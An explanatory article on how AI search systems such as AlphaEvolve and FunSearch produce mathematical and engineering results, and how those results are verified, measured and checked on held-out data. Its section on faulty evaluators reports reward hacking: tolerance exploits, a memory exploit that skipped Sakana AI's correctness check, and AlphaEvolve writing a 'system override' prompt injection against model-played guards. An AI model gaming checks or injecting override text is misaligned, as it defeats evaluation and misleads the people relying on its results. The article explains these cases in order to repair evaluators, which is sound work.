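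The size of the set takes more work, because the extra points overlap with the main part. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve's program to Deep Think, a Google DeepMind system that reasons in ordinary mathematical language, and it derived a formula with a proof:

size = p<sup>3</sup>/4 + 7p<sup>2</sup>/8 − 1/8

The formula gives 53 of the 125 points for p = 5 and 697 of 2,197 for p = 13. Counting the points directly gives the same numbers. For p = 7, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, the formula gives 128.5, so it cannot hold for every prime.

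The gain over earlier work is small. Boris Bukh and Ting-Wei Chao had already proved a bound with the same first two terms and an unspecified remainder of O(p), meaning it grows no faster than a fixed multiple of p. For AlphaEvolve's set, the remainder is exactly −1/8.

### From computed sizes to a Lean proof

The researchers compared Deep Think's formulas with the sizes they had computed for several primes. An algebra mistake would probably cause a mismatch at the first prime, so a match gave them some confidence in the proof. It could not replace the proof, because two different formulas can agree at every tested prime. Agreement at four primes would be enough to prove the formula if the size were known to be a cubic polynomial in p, but that would itself need a proof.

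Deep Think's written proof covers all the primes but could still contain errors, so in one instance the researchers used AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, to rewrite the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The argument was long but elementary, and mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained everything the proof needed.

This sequence broke down in higher dimensions:

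| Dimension | Size of AlphaEvolve's set | Formula compared with computed sizes | Check of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | p<sup>3</sup>/4 + 7p<sup>2</sup>/8 − 1/8 | Yes | Lean, in one instance |
| 4 | p<sup>4</sup>/8 + 19p<sup>3</sup>/32 + 11p<sup>2</sup>/16 + O(p<sup>3/2</sup>) | No exact formula | By hand |
| 5 | p<sup>5</sup>/16 + 47p<sup>4</sup>/128 + 177p<sup>3</sup>/256 + O(p<sup>5/2</sup>) | No exact formula | By hand |

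In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof connected the size of the set to elliptic curves, a type of curve defined by certain cubic equations. The number of points on such a curve varies irregularly around p, by up to about 2√p, so the size does not follow a simple polynomial. The computed sizes could not test the claim, because it leaves a remainder unspecified and any finite list of sizes would fit it. The proof was also too difficult for AlphaProof. The researchers had to read the proofs for four and five dimensions themselves, so confidence in these results depends on their reading.

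In both dimensions, the first two terms again match those of Bukh and Chao, whose published four-dimensional construction AlphaEvolve largely rediscovered. AlphaEvolve refined the smaller terms, which Bukh and Chao had not focused on.

### Nikodym sets and a proof written by people

AlphaEvolve supplied a starting point for constructing Nikodym sets, and a mathematician then found a better construction. A set is a Nikodym set if every point of the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The space here has q<sup>3</sup> points, where q is a prime or a power of a prime. *New Nikodym set constructions over finite fields* (Tao, 2025) describes how the work developed. Terence Tao also co-wrote the paper on 67 problems.

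AlphaEvolve began with the whole space and deleted eight surfaces of about q<sup>2</sup> points each. The tested cases suggested that the remaining q<sup>3</sup> − 8q<sup>2</sup> points form a Nikodym set. Deep Think extended the idea to more surfaces and reduced the set to about q<sup>3</sup> − 2q<sup>2</sup> log q points, though its argument was only heuristic.

The researchers then saw that deleting points at random gives the same bound with a simple proof. The proof deletes each point with a probability slightly below 2 log q / q. A line through a given point has q − 1 other points, and the chance that all of them survive is slightly above 1/q<sup>2</sup>. About q<sup>2</sup> lines pass through each point, so for large q many of these lines, on average, keep all their other points, and the chance that any point has no such line becomes tiny. A suitable set must therefore exist, but the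 proof does not construct one, so an evaluator that inspects explicit objects could not have checked the argument.

Deep Think's heuristic also suggested that deleting quadratic surfaces could beat random deletion. A typical line misses a surface of high degree with probability about 0.37 and a quadratic surface with probability 1/2, so one can delete more quadratic surfaces before the lines run out. This predicts about q<sup>3</sup> − 2.89q<sup>2</sup> log q points. The obstacle Deep Think identified is that almost every line through a point on a deleted quadratic surface meets that surface again, because a quadratic equation usually has either no solutions or two.

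Tao got around this by adding back some random points and fixing the few remaining failures with extra lines. He proved that sets of about q<sup>3</sup> − 2.44q<sup>2</sup> log q points exist for large odd q. These modifications did not come from AI tools, and people wrote the final proof. The figure of 2.89 is still a conjecture.

In two dimensions, when q is a perfect square, AlphaEvolve by itself found only sets of q<sup>2</sup> − O(q log q) points. After the researchers told it that q<sup>2</sup> − q<sup>3/2</sup> was possible, it found smaller sets, of about that size. Deep Think verified one, and Tao wrote a proof for publication. The mathematician Ferdinand Ihringer then pointed out that the construction was a special case of a known one.

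### What a Lean check certifies

Lean's core is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from definitions, basic assumptions (axioms) and theorems that Lean has already checked. A passing check shows that the formal statement is true, given those axioms, but not that it matches the intended theorem.

Suppose someone formalising the Kakeya result writes that p leaves a remainder of 0, instead of 1, when divided by 4. No prime satisfies this condition, so Lean would accept a proof of any claim about the set's size. A mistake in a definition can be just as serious. If the formal definition of a Kakeya set required a line in some direction instead of every direction, a single line of p points would qualify.

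Other mistakes are easier to notice. Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so for p = 5 the formula would give 31 + 21 − 0 = 52, one less than the true size. Attempts to prove that false statement would fail.

A person therefore still has to read the statement, every definition it uses and the list of axioms. For lean-eval, a benchmark on Lean's website, reviewers examine each new formal problem before admitting it, and a tool called comparator then verifies submitted solutions automatically.

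Reading a theorem's statement can take far less work than reading its proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a company blog post, discusses a 249-page document that OpenAI published in August 2026 with a formal proof for each of its ten results. A reader who trusts Lean must check that the formal statements match the claimed theorems but need not follow the whole argument.

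Writing the formal proof can take the most work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* gives the example of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model resolved with an 18-page proof. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalised. The same obstacle limited AlphaProof to proofs that relied on material already in mathlib.

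The time needed to develop a proof and verify it varies widely. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI said that its model took about 88 hours to develop a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17 hours.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. A family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs.

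OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, says only that the company is sharing Lean versions of "many of the proofs". Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have one. If each of the 372 families has one main result, roughly 156 are formalised and 216 are not. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* gives a different figure, from a company representative who said that about 50% of the results had appeared without full verification. The two figures may count different things.

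The unformalised results need closer scrutiny because the model attempted so many problems. If, for example, it wrote a convincing but wrong proof for 1% of the roughly 3,600 problems outside the published families, about 36 false results could enter the collection unless someone caught them. Lean would reject such proofs if the formal statements were right.

On 7 October, a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. These 17 are about 2% of the release, but that is a poor estimate of the error rate because outside experts had had little time to read the rest.

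OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the sign error, according to Fakti.bg, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) attributes the discovery to outside experts.

Most of the published reactions come from mathematicians who sampled the collection. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Alex Townsend of Cornell University said that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks that some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish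 the problems that the model failed to solve.

Some manuscripts are hard to check because experts cannot follow them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. A Lean proof could show that such a result is true, but mathematicians would still need a readable explanation to understand why.

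## Scoring performance by measurement

An evaluator can measure a program's performance only by timing it on particular machines or running it on particular data. Unlike a formal proof, which can settle a mathematical claim permanently, the resulting score is only evidence of how well the program will perform in future use. Whether the program gives the right answers is a separate question. In some of AlphaEvolve's engineering projects at Google, the evolved code could not cause a wrong answer. Other projects relied on tests and human review.

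### Ranking machines for Google's job scheduler

Borg, the system that manages Google's data centres, assigns computing jobs to machines as the jobs arrive. Each job needs processor capacity (CPU) and memory. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept more jobs even if much of its CPU is free, and engineers call this unusable capacity *stranded*. Borg uses a scoring function to help choose between machines, and AlphaEvolve evolved a new one from the version in use.

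Let c be the share of a machine's free CPU that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The evolved formula is

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The sum m/c + c/m equals 2 when the two shares are the same and grows as they move apart, so the formula favours machines where the job would use CPU and memory in balance. The terms c + m favour machines with plenty of room. Suppose a job needs 4 CPUs and 16 GB of memory:

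| Machine | Free before | c | m | Score | Free afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 CPUs, 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.00 | 4 CPUs, 16 GB |
| B | 16 CPUs, 20 GB | 0.25 | 0.8 | −4.56 | 12 CPUs, 4 GB |
| C | 40 CPUs, 160 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.20 | 36 CPUs, 144 GB |

Machine C has the highest score. Machine B has the lowest, and placing the job there would leave 12 CPUs free but very little memory.

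The formula only enters after Borg has found the machines that can run the job:

```
function place(job):
    suitable = available machines with enough room for job    # Borg's own code
    return the machine in suitable with the highest score     # evolved formula
```

Borg also considers other objectives, but the order of the steps is the same. Even a formula that returned random numbers would send every job to a machine that could run it. Google DeepMind therefore describes the scheduling decisions as "effectively correct by construction". A bad formula could still waste a lot of capacity, so the researchers had to measure how well this one worked.

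During the search, a simulator scored each formula on historical snapshots of the jobs and machines in Google's fleet. Because a formula could score well by fitting the peculiarities of one period, the researchers also tested AlphaEvolve's formula on recent workloads that the search had not used. Those tests could not reveal a mistake in the simulator itself, but real use could. After Google introduced the formula across its whole fleet, the company's measurements agreed with the simulator. Google reports that the formula recovers an average of 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. The white paper does not explain how the company measured this.

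The researchers preferred AlphaEvolve to deep reinforcement learning, the approach behind AlphaTensor, partly because the evolved code performed better and was easier to understand, debug and deploy. An engineer can work out by hand how the evolved formula would make Borg rank two machines in an unusual situation, which is much harder with a neural network.

### Tile sizes for matrix multiplication

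Google trains its Gemini language models on Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), its own AI chips. Much of the work is multiplying large matrices. A *kernel*, a small program written for the chip, does this in pieces called tiles. If the tiles are too large, they don't fit in the chip's fast memory, and if they are too small, the chip spends extra time moving data. The best size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip and the compiler.

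AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that picks the tile size for a matrix multiplication kernel. Each entry of the product is a sum, and a sum of 1,000 terms is the same whether the chip adds them in groups of 100 or 250, apart from tiny rounding differences. A poor rule could therefore slow the kernel down, but it would not make the results wrong.

The evaluator timed the kernel on real TPUs, so its scores did not depend on the accuracy of a simulator. The researchers collected the matrix shapes that Google engineers were using, gave half to the search and held out the other half. The evolved rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the expert-designed rule did, and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures suggest that the kernel had accounted for about a twentieth of the training time.

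The rule's success on the held-out shapes shows that it had not simply memorised the best tile size for each shape in the search. But both halves came from the same collection, so the test is weaker evidence of how the rule would perform on shapes that engineers might need for a future model or chip. AlphaEvolve could search again for those shapes. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve cut months of engineering work on the kernel to days of automated experiments.

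### Chip circuits and attention code

In two other projects, AlphaEvolve rewrote the part that did the calculation, so a bad change could produce wrong answers.

The researchers asked AlphaEvolve to reduce the area and power consumption of an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit. Engineers had already optimised the circuit's description in Verilog, a language for specifying hardware, but AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. Google required any proposal to pass "robust verification methods", and TPU designers confirmed that the new version was correct. The white paper doesn't specify the methods or give figures for the area or power saved.

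The saving may have been available without AlphaEvolve, because the synthesis tools that turn Verilog into a physical design found the same improvement independently. Google DeepMind presents the result as a sign that AlphaEvolve can help earlier in the design process. In a May 2026 post, the company quotes its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, as saying AlphaEvolve proposed a "counterintuitive yet efficient" circuit that is now part of the next generation of TPUs. It is unclear from the post whether this is the same circuit.

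The other project concerned attention, the central calculation in the neural networks behind most language models. Google's compiler translates attention code into a lower-level form, which it optimises heavily. AlphaEvolve edited this lower-level code for a widely used model running on graphics processors. Engineers normally read such code only when debugging, and it is not designed for people to edit.

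The evaluator compared every modified version with the original on random inputs. This catches most mistakes with little compute, but it can miss rare ones. A version that fails on one input in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random tests. Human experts therefore examined the final version and confirmed that it was correct for all possible inputs, which they only had to do once.

The attention kernel became 32% faster, and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs became 15% faster. The overall gain is therefore between 15% and 32%, depending on how much of the total time each part took.

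### Faster computation on encrypted data

Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, applied the same approach to a field where mistakes can have serious consequences. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, but makes calculations hundreds to hundreds of thousands of times more demanding. The researchers, most of whom work at Google, started from well-optimised code for two encryption schemes: TFHE, which encrypts bits or small whole numbers, and CKKS, which encrypts whole lists of numbers.

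The evaluation system was designed to prevent wrong results and weakened encryption. For TFHE, it encrypts random inputs, runs the candidate on them, decrypts the results and compares them with the expected answers. For CKKS, it compares the candidate's output with the correct output on a hidden test set. It can also reject changes that take the encryption below a standard level of security, and it includes long calculations to test whether the data can still be decrypted. Candidates that passed were timed on actual TPUs, excluding compilation time.

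The researchers timed a complete operation rather than just the part being changed, because moving data between chips can cancel out the gain from a faster part. AlphaEvolve's search took up to 24 hours on 100 TPUs. It made the main TFHE operation 2.5 times as fast, cutting its time from 10 to 4 milliseconds. The two CKKS operations became 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast.

The largest single gain for TFHE came from deleting an instruction that converted numbers to an 8-bit format. The numbers were already in bf16, a 16-bit format that can represent every whole number up to 256 exactly but rounds 257. Like AlphaDev's swap move, the deletion is safe under a precondition, which is that the numbers at this point are always between 0 and 255. If programmers later changed the earlier steps to allow larger numbers, the code could give wrong results, and they would need to repeat the tests.

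According to Gorantala and colleagues, automatically proving that the old and new code are equivalent is an unsolved research problem. For now, a programmer reviews the best candidate before adding it to the library.

### FunSearch's rules for packing bins

Borg's task is a version of bin packing, a classic problem that FunSearch also tackled. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program must put each into a bin of fixed capacity without knowing what will come next, using as few bins as possible. Two simple, widely used rules are *first fit*, which puts the item in the first bin with enough room, and *best fit*, which puts it in the fullest bin that still has room.

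FunSearch evolved a function that gives each bin a priority, starting from the best-fit heuristic. The evaluator packed sample lists of items and counted the bins used. Romera-Paredes and colleagues compared this count with a lower bound on the bins any packing would need, even with the whole list known in advance. No rule can use fewer bins than the lower bound, so the excess over it never understates how far a rule is from optimal.

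They used two kinds of list. In the OR-Library benchmarks, item sizes are spread evenly between 20 and 100, and each bin holds 150. The four sets, OR1 to OR4, contain increasingly long lists. In the other kind, sizes follow a Weibull distribution, a bell-like curve that resembles many real scheduling problems, and each bin holds 100. FunSearch evolved one rule on lists as long as those in OR1 and another on five Weibull lists of 5,000 items. The table shows the percentage of excess bins:

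| Test lists | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR2 | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| OR3 | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| OR4 | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull, 10,000 items | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

Both rules worked even better on longer lists than on those used in the search, but the longer lists all had the same range and pattern of item sizes as the search lists.

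*An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) works out what the 11 if-then conditions in the rule for the OR-Library lists amount to. If an item would leave at most 7 units free in some bin, the rule picks a bin with a tight fit. Otherwise, it puts the item in the first bin that would have more than 21 units left, so it never leaves a gap of 8 to 21 units.

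For example, suppose the next item has size 60 and the only open bin has 75 units free. Best fit would use that bin and leave a gap of 15, which nothing could fill because no item is smaller than 20. FunSearch's rule opens a new bin instead and keeps the 75 units for a better match. This uses an extra bin now to try to save bins later, so it only helps on long lists. Herrmann and Pallez found that best fit does better on lists of fewer than 90 items. If items of size 10 could arrive, they could use the gap of 15, and the reason for opening a new bin would no longer hold.

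### Tests on other kinds of list

In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) tested whether such rules work on lists unlike those used to evolve them. They compared five rules evolved with language models, three of them from FunSearch, with five designed by people. Their 6,064 lists came from 12 existing data sets with very different item sizes, list lengths and bin capacities.

Best fit came first overall, using on average 5.85% more bins than the lower bound. FunSearch's Weibull rule used 113.21% more on average and came last on every data set, including the one with Weibull-distributed items, whose parameters differed from those in the search.

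FunSearch's rule for the OR-Library lists did much better and came second overall, possibly because it works like first fit, an established rule, when the bins are large. In a bin that holds 10,000 units, an item will nearly always leave more than 21 free, so the rule puts it in the first bin with enough room.

The researchers also tried to improve the evolved rules by adjusting their numerical constants. This changed the average result by no more than 2.5% in either direction, so poorly chosen constants don't explain the failures.

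Sim and colleagues also confirmed FunSearch's original result. On fresh Weibull lists of 5,000 items with the original parameters, they measured an excess of 0.69%, compared with 4.14% for best fit. Their findings limit how widely the result applies but do not contradict it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had claimed that their rules generalise to longer lists, not to other distributions, and they expected engineers to create specialised rules automatically for each application. A specialised rule is a reasonable choice for someone who knows what items to expect, but best fit is safer otherwise. The estimated cost of $800 to $1,400 for a FunSearch experiment also matters.

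More broadly, Herrmann and Pallez argue that beating best fit here is weak evidence of a mathematical discovery. They found no earlier research on rules designed for these particular distributions, although people had used the OR-Library lists as benchmarks since 1990. Best fit uses no knowledge about the items, so it is a natural baseline but perhaps not a demanding one.

To show how easy the problem was, they wrote a simpler rule with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

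```
function choose_bin(item, bins):
    tight = bins that would have at most a units left
    if tight is not empty:
        return the fullest bin in tight
    roomy = open bins that would have at least b units left
    if roomy is not empty:
        return the first bin in roomy
    return a new bin
```

With a = 5 and b = 24, this rule needed 0.71% fewer bins than FunSearch's rule on the OR-Library distribution. A variant that picks the emptiest of the roomy bins did 0.12% better than FunSearch's on the Weibull distribution. Finding good values for a and b took a few minutes on a laptop.

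Some points favour FunSearch. Herrmann and Pallez chose a and b separately for each distribution, and with fixed values their rule is just as specialised as FunSearch's. They also found the rule by studying FunSearch's programs, and they acknowledge that knowing in advance that something better than best fit existed probably helped.

The researchers had more trouble understanding the Weibull rule, which subtracts from each bin's score the score of the previous bin in the list. They could not see why this worked by reading FunSearch's code, so they had to run experiments on the rule's behaviour, as they would have done with a program they could not read. Reading the code was also not enough for a user to know when the rule would fail.

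The FunSearch team does not appear to have published a reply to either paper. Several later projects still test their rules mainly on Weibull lists. *GigaEvo* (2025), an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, reports reducing the excess from 0.68% to 0.55% with about 200 calls to a language model. *POETS* (2026) reports that a FunSearch-style system matched the original result with a tenth of the evaluations. It searches on lists of 5,000 items and calls the lists of 10,000 items "out-of-distribution", although the item sizes follow the same distribution. *TIDE* (2026) tests more broadly by varying bin capacity and list length, but its additional benchmark still has only Weibull-distributed items.

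### Hidden test data in CVEvolve

Held-out data can also show when a search should stop. *CVEvolve* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Argonne National Laboratory that develops programs for processing scientific images. An AI agent writes the candidate programs and the evaluation code, based on a user's description of the task. After each round, a separate agent tests the new candidate on images that the first agent never sees.

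In one experiment, the task was to find bright spots called Bragg peaks in X-ray images of a crystalline sample. The researchers scored each program by F1, which is 1 if the program finds every real peak and reports no false ones. The search used only one image, and the score on that image kept rising until it was almost 1. On a second image, hidden from the search, the score was highest in round 5 and fell sharply after round 9. An evaluator with only the first image would have chosen one of the later programs, which were worse at the task.

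The researchers selected the program from round 5, which scored 0.788 on the hidden image, compared with 0.298 for the baseline. That score is probably too optimistic, because they used the hidden image to choose the program. If 20 equally good programs get scores that vary at random, the best score will on average be almost 1.9 standard deviations above their true level. An unbiased estimate would need a third image that played no part in the choice. The hidden image was also fairly similar to the first, because the researchers made each from half of the images in one scan.

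Overfitting was a much smaller problem in another task, which had more data. The task was to work out how far one microscope image had shifted relative to another. The researchers had 809 pairs of images and hid 10% of them. The best program had an average error of 0.11 on the visible pairs and 0.12 on the hidden ones.

For a task with only five hidden pairs of images, Du and colleagues rejected the program with the best hidden score because they thought the score might be due to chance. Instead, they chose one that did well on both the visible and hidden pairs.

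### Google DeepMind's deployment claims

In its May 2026 post, Google DeepMind lists results from a year of using AlphaEvolve. Some of the main ones are:

| Application | Reported result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConsensus, which corrects errors in DNA sequencing | 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants | The model before the change |
| Planning the flow of power in electricity grids | A neural network finds workable solutions in over 88% of cases | 14% before |
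| Simulating molecules on a quantum computer | Circuits with a tenth of the error | Circuits optimised by conventional methods |
| Spanner, Google's database | 20% less "write amplification" (extra data written to storage) | Not stated |
| Klarna, a payments company | Training of a large model twice as fast | Not stated |
| FM Logistic, a logistics company | 10.4% more efficient routes | Its previous, heavily optimised routes |
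| Schrödinger, a chemistry software company | About four times the speed in training and running its models | Not stated |

The post does not describe an independent measurement of any of these results. It quotes a director at PacBio, which makes sequencing machines, saying that the DeepConsensus change gives "meaningfully higher accuracy rates", and a technical lead at Schrödinger praising the increase in speed. Both companies use the results and could notice a failure, but neither quotation confirms the figure.

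Engineers can test a proposed power flow against the limits of the grid, much as an evaluator tests a mathematical construction. But the 88% depends on which cases they try, so an outsider would need the same cases to confirm it. The length of FM Logistic's new routes is easy to add up, but the improvement also depends on how good the old routes were. The company saves over 15,000 kilometres a year. If this figure and the 10.4% refer to the same routes, those routes totalled only about 144,000 kilometres a year before the change.

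Outsiders could repeat FunSearch's measurements because the researchers published the rules and the method for generating the lists. The fleet, the databases and the customers' models in the post are private, so outsiders could confirm those results only if the owners gave them access.

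## How searches exploited faulty evaluators and how the faults were repaired

A search can exploit an evaluator's mistakes without any intention to cheat, because it keeps whatever scores highest, whether or not the score is correct. Suppose one object in a million triggers a flaw that gives it a high score. A person who tests a few hundred objects will almost certainly never find one, but a search that tests five million has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one, and will then build on it.

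Many flaws are easier to find than this because the score rises gradually as a candidate approaches them, so the search can move towards the exploit in small steps, as it would towards a real solution. Once an exploit appears, evolution multiplies it, because high-scoring programs become parents. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one exploit with an inflated score can take over the choice of parents and make the rest of the search meaningless. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reports such a case in one run of a scheduling task, where the 69 best programs all used the same exploit and more than a third of all candidates got the score it produced.

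A language model can also read the evaluator's rules if the prompt contains them. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve the scoring code for a problem about how far a stack of blocks can lean over the edge of a table. The code rejected any stack within a small margin of tipping, called FLOAT_TOLERANCE. The evolved program used the same constant to keep its stack exactly two tolerances from the tipping point. That was legitimate, but a program can exploit a gap in the rules in the same way.

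Terence Tao wrote on his blog on 5 November 2025 that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good" at finding exploits in the team's verification code, and that designing code without them took considerable human effort.

### Tolerances and the polygon problem

Computers round most numbers, so evaluators often treat two values as equal if they differ by a tiny amount. Tao describes how AlphaEvolve exploited this tolerance in a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős, where the task was to find a convex polygon in which every vertex has four other vertices at the same distance from it. The first evaluator accepted distances that agreed to high precision, and AlphaEvolve placed many of the vertices at almost the same point.

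Suppose the tolerance is 10<sup>−9</sup>. Take an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1 and cut off each corner at a distance ε = 10<sup>−10</sup> along both sides. The result is a convex hexagon with three long sides and three sides of length ε. From any vertex, the distances to the four vertices at the other two corners are approximately

1 − 2ε,  1 − 1.5ε,  1 − 1.5ε  and  1 − ε

The largest and smallest values differ by 10<sup>−10</sup>, a tenth of the tolerance, so the evaluator would accept the hexagon as the solution to an open problem. Tightening the tolerance to 10<sup>−12</sup> would not help, because the search could cut the corners at 10<sup>−13</sup>.

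Georgiev and colleagues repaired the score by scaling the polygon to a standard size, then dividing the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side. In the hexagon, the distances deviate from their average by up to about ε/2 and the shortest side is ε, so the new error is about 1/(2ε), or five billion, and it grows as the vertices get closer together. Dividing by the side itself would give about 1/2 for every small ε, so the search would gain nothing by moving the vertices apart. With the repaired score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three other vertices at the same distance from it, but none in which every vertex has four.

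The researchers still used tolerances for other problems, such as finding spherical t-designs. A spherical t-design is a set of points on a sphere such that every polynomial of degree up to t has the same average over the points as over the whole sphere. They accepted a set if its total error was below 10<sup>−8</sup>, and reported a set of 198 points for t = 19, which improved on the published record. They call such sets high-precision candidates and leave it to future work to prove that exact designs exist nearby.

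### Conditions checked only at certain points

The moving sofa problem asks for the largest flat shape that can get around a right-angled corner in a corridor one unit wide. AlphaEvolve proposed a path as a list of positions and rotations. The evaluator started with a shape that filled the corridor and removed every point that left the corridor as the shape moved along the path.

If the evaluator checked only the positions listed in a path, the path could list just two, one before the corner and one after it. A rectangle one unit wide and of any length would fit the corridor at both positions, so it could score an unlimited area even if it never turned the corner. Tao compares this to "clipping", in which video game objects pass through walls, and the team designed its scoring to prevent it.

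Checks of conditions on functions have the same weakness. Georgiev and colleagues mention evaluators that checked a condition such as "f is positive everywhere" only at selected points. An evaluator that tested only whole numbers would accept cos(2πx) − 0.5 as positive, because the function equals 0.5 at every whole number, even though it equals −1.5 halfway between them.

The first problem in the project failed in a related way. It asked for a function f that keeps the integral of f(x)f(x + t) large for every shift t between 0 and 1, relative to the square of the integral of f. The evaluator estimated the integrals numerically, by adding up values at a finite number of points. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that made these estimates badly wrong. The scores were impossibly high, since mathematicians had already proved that the true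 ratio cannot exceed 0.411. The researchers say they would now allow only step functions with steps of fixed width, which had worked for the autocorrelation problems.

### Degenerate solutions

Some candidates satisfy the formula but are of no interest, such as the hexagon above. Another example is a set of parallel or nearly parallel cylinders in the problem of arranging seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius so that each touches all the others.

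Two cylinders of radius 1 touch if their axes are exactly 2 apart. The usual formula for the distance between two lines divides by a number that approaches zero as the lines become parallel, which magnifies rounding errors. Nearly parallel lines can also be closest to each other far from the origin. For example, two lines at an angle of 0.001 radians that are 5 units apart sideways near the origin are closest about 5,000 units away. Georgiev and colleagues therefore required every contact to happen inside a cube with sides of length 100.

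A degenerate solution can also have a correct score. Sidorenko's conjecture is an inequality about how often a small pattern appears in a large network. The researchers were looking for a counterexample, but constant networks, in which all pairs of points have the same density of connections, always make the two sides equal. Such a network seems close to violating the inequality, so a search could stay there forever. The researchers added a penalty for networks that were almost constant, and AlphaEvolve still found no counterexample. The penalty would also have discouraged a real counterexample that was close to constant.

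### A language model inside the evaluator

Georgiev and colleagues tried two games in which the evaluator called a language model. Scoring one program took dozens or hundreds of calls, so they used cheap models.

In the first game, the evolved program had to identify a hidden mathematical function. A correct guess earned 1,000 units. The program could buy the function's value at a point for 1 unit, or ask an "oracle" a question for 10. The oracle was a language model that had access to the function and was instructed to answer only simple questions and never reveal it.

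Early programs asked sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Later ones used wordings that sometimes led the oracle to reveal the function, for example by starting to discuss whether 1/(x + 6) is periodic. The programs that extracted the answer fastest scored best. The researchers then allowed only "yes" and "no" and counted any other reply as "yes". This stopped the oracle from revealing the function, but the cheap model often answered difficult questions wrongly, so the score remained unreliable.

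The second game was a logic puzzle with three guards. One always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third tells the truth only about Door A. Prizes of $0, $100 and $110 are behind three doors, and the player can ask two yes-or-no questions. Language models played the guards in all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes, and the score was the average prize.

AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that always wins $110 if the guards follow their rules, but it scored only $83 because the models playing the guards could not reliably answer questions such as what they would say if asked something else. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. The generator then proposed a prompt injection, a message designed to override a model's instructions, commenting that "we attack the framework of the simulation itself". The final version, which told the guard that a system override had suspended its personality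 and that it must answer truthfully, scored the full $110.

That message would not work on real guards, because the liar would still lie. The evaluator had scored a correct strategy too low and given an invalid one full marks. Selection alone can explain the polygon result, but here the generator described the trick in words before using it. The search would have kept the trick even without that plan.

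### Sakana AI's CUDA kernels

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models and evolutionary search to write CUDA kernels, programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors. The company claimed that the system's kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code in PyTorch, a common machine learning library.

Outside readers then tested the kernels. In its update of 22 February, reproduced in *AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana AI thanked one of them, who posts as main_horse, for identifying that the system had found a way to cheat. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* quotes the company as also saying that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

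A flaw in the correctness check can also produce a false speed record, because a kernel that doesn't have to be correct can skip the work. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes common exploits in tests of GPU kernels. In one, the kernel does nothing, and the evaluator reads its output from memory that was used before. If the correct answer from an earlier run is still there, the empty kernel passes, and it is extremely fast. In another, the program contains a CUDA kernel but never calls it, and uses a standard library routine instead.

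Sakana AI apologised and said it was revising its paper. It also said it had strengthened the correctness check and the timing code to remove "many" of the loopholes, so some may remain.

Checking results against a limit on what is plausible can catch some of these errors before publication. If a processor can read at most 1,000 gigabytes per second, a kernel that has to read 4 gigabytes cannot finish in less than 4 milliseconds. A faster time means the kernel skipped some of the work or the timer is wrong.

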